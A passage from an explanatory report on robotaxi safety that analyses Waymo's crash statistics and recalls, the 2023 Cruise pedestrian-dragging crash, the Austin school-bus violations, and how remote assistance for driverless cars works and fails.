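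They then corrected for two biases. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the recorded human rate is too low. Robotaxis also do much of their driving in dense districts, where people crash more often per mile than in the rest of the county, so the researchers gave those districts more weight. After these adjustments, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Rivers reports that the company has more recently put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

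This is good evidence that the cars have hurt fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets. Small errors in the adjustments could not explain reductions this large. Waymo did the work, but the crash reports are public, so outsiders can check much of it.

The figures for the worst crashes are less precise than they look because there are so few of these crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 30 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo had three. That is a 90% reduction, but because of chance, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 98%. Deaths are even rarer, so RAND's problem applies again.

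An average over past miles is also weak evidence of safety on new kinds of road. For example, results from city streets do not establish how safe the cars are at 65 mph beside a road crew. A crash rate also leaves out errors that happened to do no harm. Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026 did not add to its crash count because no worker was standing in the way.

### How a good average can hide a long tail

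The crash rates and the recalls are consistent, because no single number can describe a fleet's safety. In a hypothetical example, human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles, nearly all from drinking, speeding and inattention. A robotaxi fleet avoids all of these crashes but mishandles 1,000 rare situations, each of which causes one serious crash per 100 billion miles. Together, these situations cause one serious crash per 100 million miles.

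The fleet is 95% safer than human drivers. After its first 100 million miles, it has probably had about one serious crash. If engineers fix the cause, 999 of the 1,000 situations remain, so the next crash will almost certainly be of a kind that nobody has seen. Passengers would still be right to prefer the fleet to a taxi with a human driver, even though critics could correctly say that almost all of the tail remains.

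A long tail does not by itself make driverless cars unacceptable. Human drivers also crash in odd ways, and many of these crashes appear in police reports. Public safety depends on the total harm, and Waymo's total on city streets has so far been low.

But a low average is a weaker guide to the future for a fleet than for human drivers, because cars with shared software can all acquire the same new fault on the same night. The average also changes if the company moves into places where its weak points are more common, and a hazard that has so far only damaged bumpers may kill people at higher speed. For those reasons, California was justified in restricting Waymo on freeways, even if the cars' overall record remained better than that of human drivers. The incidents kept recurring after three attempts to stop them, and they were harmless partly because of where people happened to be standing.

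### What a count of recalls measures

The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* puts the total at six, and the two November filings bring it to eight. Half of them came in 2026, but the fleet was also growing, so the increase does not by itself show that the cars were getting worse. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on the school buses, supplies the figure missing between 2024 and 2026.

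| Recall filed | Subject | Vehicles covered |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Towed pickup | 444 |
| June 2024 | Utility pole | 672 |
| May 2025 | Chains and gates | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | School buses | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Flooded lanes | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Hand signals | 4,488 |

The number of cars covered rose tenfold in less than three years. A larger fleet drives more miles and meets more rare situations, even if each car handles them as well as before. Waymo filed two recalls over roughly 47 million miles between February 2024 and January 2025, two over about 140 million miles in the following year, and four over perhaps 170 million miles from February to early December 2026. That is one recall per 23 million, 70 million and 43 million miles respectively. There is no clear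 trend, and eight recalls are far too few to find one. Hogan's article links to Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If Waymo carries out that plan, it could have more recalls each year while its cars become safer per mile.

Driving on new types of road adds new hazards. Both freeway recalls concern a service that was not open to the public before November 2025, and earlier miles on city streets were unlikely to reveal the fault. A company that drove only in a few sunny suburbs would have fewer recalls, but its software would not necessarily be better.

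The number and timing of recalls also depend on what a developer decides to report and when. Waymo filed the recall for chains and gates in May 2025, more than four months after the repaired software had reached every car and a year after NHTSA began to investigate. It filed the recall for the pole less than three weeks after the collision. In June 2026, Koopman asked why Waymo had not filed its quick fixes as recalls from the start, and whether it had made other fixes that the public didn't know about. A developer that promptly files a recall for every small fault will have more recalls than one that updates its software without publicity and files only when asked.

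## Asking for help and stopping: San Francisco 2023 and Austin 2026

Many of the errors behind Waymo's recalls would have mattered less if the cars had stopped in time or consulted a person. Driverless cars can do both, but neither always works. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then dragged her while pulling over. In Austin in 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, consulted a remote assistant and drove past the bus after the assistant gave the wrong answer.

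### The Cruise crash, second by second

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal had cleared the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, threw her in front of the robotaxi and left the scene.

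Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman merged the timelines from both documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
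| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and records a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software detects a fault in the car's motion and begins to stop it |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian only by braking no later than the moment she landed in its lane, and concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman is less forgiving, because the car was already tracking her when the Nissan hit her a few feet away, and the industry advertises reactions faster than a human's. Exponent acknowledges, in agreement with Koopman, that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

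### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by the type of object involved and which side of the car was struck. It cautiously treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a person, so the robotaxi's trouble classifying the woman made no difference to its response. Uber's software in Tempe had done nearly the opposite with its "other" label.

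The software had no equally cautious rule about her position. It took the position from the tracking data just before impact, when the lidar could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The track placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact. That called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in that lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and drove on to find another.

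Engineers call the goal of such a fallback manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman objects that the term overstates how safe the manoeuvre is. Pulling over is still driving, and it is safe only if the software correctly locates the people nearby. Here the car acted on a confident but wrong side-impact reading, and it pulled over using the same tracking data that had just misplaced the pedestrian.

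Other evidence contradicted that reading. The left side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because the rotation of its left rear wheel did not match that of the other wheels. Without that mismatch, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The wheel sensors helped because they did not depend on the lidar, the cameras or the map, even though the software interpreted their data as a fault in the car.

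If a person's position is uncertain after an impact, they may be under the car, so a safer rule would keep the car still until someone has checked. A stationary car can cause a crash, especially on a motorway, but that danger was much smaller on this 25 mph street.

Waymo described its post-collision procedure in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, whose office published it with letters from Aurora (2026) and other companies. An alert should reach remote staff about a tenth of a second after a collision, but the car "is designed to pull over with or without this confirmation". Unless the car first makes sure that nobody is underneath, pulling over could repeat what happened in San Francisco.

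### The people who were watching

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. According to one account, they could "see and hear the bumps". The car had stood still for only 0.05 seconds before pulling over. If it had waited ten seconds, a person would have had live video and sound before it moved. Koopman recommends such a brief wait.

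It is less certain that waiting would have saved her from being dragged. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team rated it as minor based on information from the remote staff, and the team took two hours to raise the rating. A bystander called the emergency services, and the investigation found no sign that Cruise did. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman imagines that the car had waited, and that an operator had told it to pull over and then ignored the signs that it was dragging someone. He suggests that few people would call that operator blameless.

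Koopman also suspects that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. That criticism had a basis, and stopping can still cause serious problems. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a San Francisco blackout during which hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in junctions and blocked emergency vehicles. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to move a stalled Waymo.

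### School buses and the December 2025 recall

Texas requires drivers in both directions on an undivided road to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. According to Waymo's NHTSA recall filing (25E-084), some of its cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

The cause was a conflict between waiting for school buses and keeping out of their way. Waymo's software already had a feature that kept cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could detect a bus but mispredict what the bus was about to do, classify the waiting car as an obstruction, and drive on to clear the road.

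In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past the bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way for a bus over waiting for it. No collision had occurred, but Michigan Public (2025) quotes a letter from the Austin school district about a Waymo that passed a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, "while the student was still in the road."

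By late November the district had documented 19 violations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of the incidents happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about software updates. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the final version.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when students were getting on and off buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo would comply. Waymo refused, according to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He suggests Waymo could also have used bus-tracking data to avoid the buses or put safety drivers in its cars. Pausing for a few hours a day would have disrupted service only modestly and avoided a known fault while engineers checked the repair.

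Waymo claimed that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Human drivers set a low standard, with an estimated 39.3 million illegal passes in a year, but a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses each group encountered.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

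At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next, largely from video.

An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver went by before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed illegally in all, and nobody was hurt.

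This fault differed from the one Waymo had described in its recall. The car had stopped, stayed put and flagged its uncertainty in a sensible place. It still broke the same law, even though the November update may have worked as intended.

The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No", and by early December 2026 it had apparently published no probable cause. Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it had identified came after the recall's software update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it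 has received no citations since March. That may reflect real improvement, but citations also depend on someone recording the violation, and Koopman notes that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras.

### Asking when doubt exceeds a threshold

The simplest rule for remote assistance compares the software's estimated doubt *u* with a threshold *τ*:

ask if *u* > *τ*, otherwise carry on

This leaves two kinds of error. Some misreadings never produce enough doubt to trigger a request, often because the strange object has familiar features. Others trigger one, but the human gives the wrong answer. If the monitor flags a share *f* of *N* misreadings, and assistants are wrong about a share *h* of those, the number left uncorrected is

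*N*(1 − *f*) + *N* × *f* × *h*

Suppose there are 1,000 misreadings, the monitor flags 70% of them, and the assistants err on 5% of those flagged. The car never asks for help with 300, and the assistants answer 35 of the other 700 wrongly, so 335 remain. In this example, better detection of doubt would reduce the total far more than better advice. Perfect assistants would still leave 300, while a monitor that flagged 90% would leave 145 with the same imperfect assistants, of which 100 would be unflagged and 45 answered wrongly.

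Even this rule does not cover the Cruise car, because the car acted before anyone could answer. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman asks what happens if a system fails to seek help, cannot stay safe while it waits, or receives bad advice. In San Francisco the system failed to seek help, and in Austin it received bad advice.

### What a lower threshold costs

A developer can catch more misreadings by lowering the threshold for asking for help, but the car will then also ask about more things it has read correctly. Waymo told Markey that its cars ask when more context may help, "even if the [automated driving system] can confidently proceed", and called this a helpful redundancy. Asking about a correct reading is harmless only if the answer cannot make things worse.

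In a hypothetical example, the software misreads 1,000 of a million situations. Assistants answer wrongly on 5% of the misreadings they receive, and their answers turn 1% of the correct readings into errors.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Misreadings flagged | 700 | 900 |
| Correct readings flagged | 9,990 (1%) | 49,950 (5%) |
| Total requests | 10,690 | 50,850 |
| Misreadings never flagged | 300 | 100 |
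| Misreadings the assistant fails to correct | 35 | 45 |
| Correct readings the assistant spoils | about 100 | about 500 |
| Errors left | about 435 | about 645 |

Here the lower threshold nearly quintuples the work and leaves more errors. It would leave fewer errors only if assistants changed fewer than about one in 210 correct readings to incorrect ones. The total counts all errors equally, although a wrong "wait" usually causes a delay and a wrong "go" can kill someone. The Austin error probably belongs in the row for correct readings that assistants changed to incorrect ones, since the car had already stopped for the bus.

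Workload also limits how much assistants can help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars that drive more than four million miles a week. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people working without breaks could handle 8,400 requests an hour, or about one for every 2.8 miles driven. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but if a blackout made 500 cars ask at once, the last would wait about four minutes, probably in the middle of a junction.

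The car resolves most of its requests for help before an assistant replies. This saves labour, but a request does not guarantee that a human will check the situation.

### What the assistant sees, and when

Remote assistants rely on what the car transmits. In San Francisco, the remote staff received a three-second clip of the collision and a live connection to the car. Neither that clip nor a 14-second video that arrived three minutes later showed the dragging. The NTSB has not disclosed what the assistant saw in the Austin case, so the mistake could have come from a poor view, a misunderstanding or haste. The four human drivers who had already passed the bus may also have made the road look open.

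Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American remote-assistance centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 25 mph, a car travels 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds. The remote assistant takes longer than that to think, and Waymo says a full exchange takes "a matter of seconds". In five seconds, the car would travel 56 metres. Remote assistance therefore cannot help with a sudden hazard, and Waymo doesn't claim that it can.

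Delay matters less once a car has stopped, but the scene can still change. A bus might switch on its lights after the car has sent the picture, so the answer should apply only to the moment the picture shows. Waymo's software is supposed to keep checking advice against current conditions.

Waymo measures its assistants by correctness and handling time. It needs handling times to plan staffing, but timing assistants gives them a reason not to wait for a clearer view. The company also removes assistants from live work immediately after a mistake, until they have retrained. In 2025, it had TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audit the training and practice. The audit confirmed that the programme followed an industry guideline, which is useful evidence about procedures, but it gives no error rate.

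### How to phrase the question

The question in Austin covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could mean either that it was another vehicle or that it was a school bus with its lights off. A better question might be "Are any red lights flashing or stop arms out?", with "yes", "no" and "cannot tell" as the possible answers. The car would stay where it was unless it received a "no".

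The car should also combine the answer with its own evidence. Suppose that its software puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and that assistants are right 95% of the time whether the signals are on or off. After a "No", the probability that they are on is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

A 32% chance of driving past children who are boarding a bus is far too high. The car should keep waiting or consult a second assistant. But the same blurred image could mislead both assistants, and second opinions add to the workload. A developer could reserve second opinions for answers that allow a car to pass a school bus, enter a closed road or move after a collision.

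### Advice or control

The companies say their assistants advise and do not drive. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck acts on a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so, and pulls over safely if nobody replies. May Mobility's assistants can approve choices outside a vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but the onboard software must validate those choices. Waymo's cars can also reject advice.

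This division of labour has advantages over remote driving. If an assistant suggests a path around a parked lorry and a cyclist then appears, the car can wait, whereas a remote driver would have to notice the cyclist on delayed video. A lost connection is also less dangerous when the car can control itself.

But the safeguard is weakest for the most important questions. A car that has detected a cyclist can reject a path that crosses the cyclist, but if it requests help because its software cannot determine whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. In Austin, the assistant had no steering wheel or pedals, yet the answer apparently determined whether the car moved.

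The companies' letters imply that remote operators have no responsibility for safety because they do not steer, which Koopman calls "really problematic" in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, he replaces the split between driver and assistant with six roles, including supervisor, decision-maker and responder, and gives each a part in safety. He is right about the Austin case, where the person who answered was in effect a decision-maker. But the assistant is not solely to blame, because the company wrote the question, chose the picture and decided what a "No" would permit.

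Remote assistance is appealing because engineers do not have to solve every corner case in advance. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, accepts that there are too many to train on but stresses that handing them to people creates new safety duties. The human assistant made a mistake about a stopped school bus, even though that is not an unusual case.

### What the Senate inquiry found

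In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a member of the commerce committee, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles received remote help. Tesla said its staff could take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, which goes beyond assistance. Among the companies that gave figures, average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit.

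Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad. About half of its assistants worked in the Philippines, where they needed a local driving licence but not an American one. The Senate report raises two possible explanations for the Austin case, that the assistant lacked a U.S. licence or received outdated information over a slow connection, but neither looks likely. The NTSB had located the assistant in Michigan, and a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter when the bus was standing still with its stop arms out. The report's stronger argument is that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

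Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its system, since the car resolves most of them itself. That is a fair objection to using the number alone, but it doesn't justify withholding it. Markey told NHTSA that the refusals raise questions about how autonomous the cars are. Yet a low rate of requests can mean that a car fails to request help when it should, and if regulators treated every request as a weakness, they would give developers a reason to raise the threshold for making one. More useful figures would be how often assistants answer wrongly, how often cars follow those wrong answers, and how many errors discovered later had never prompted a request.
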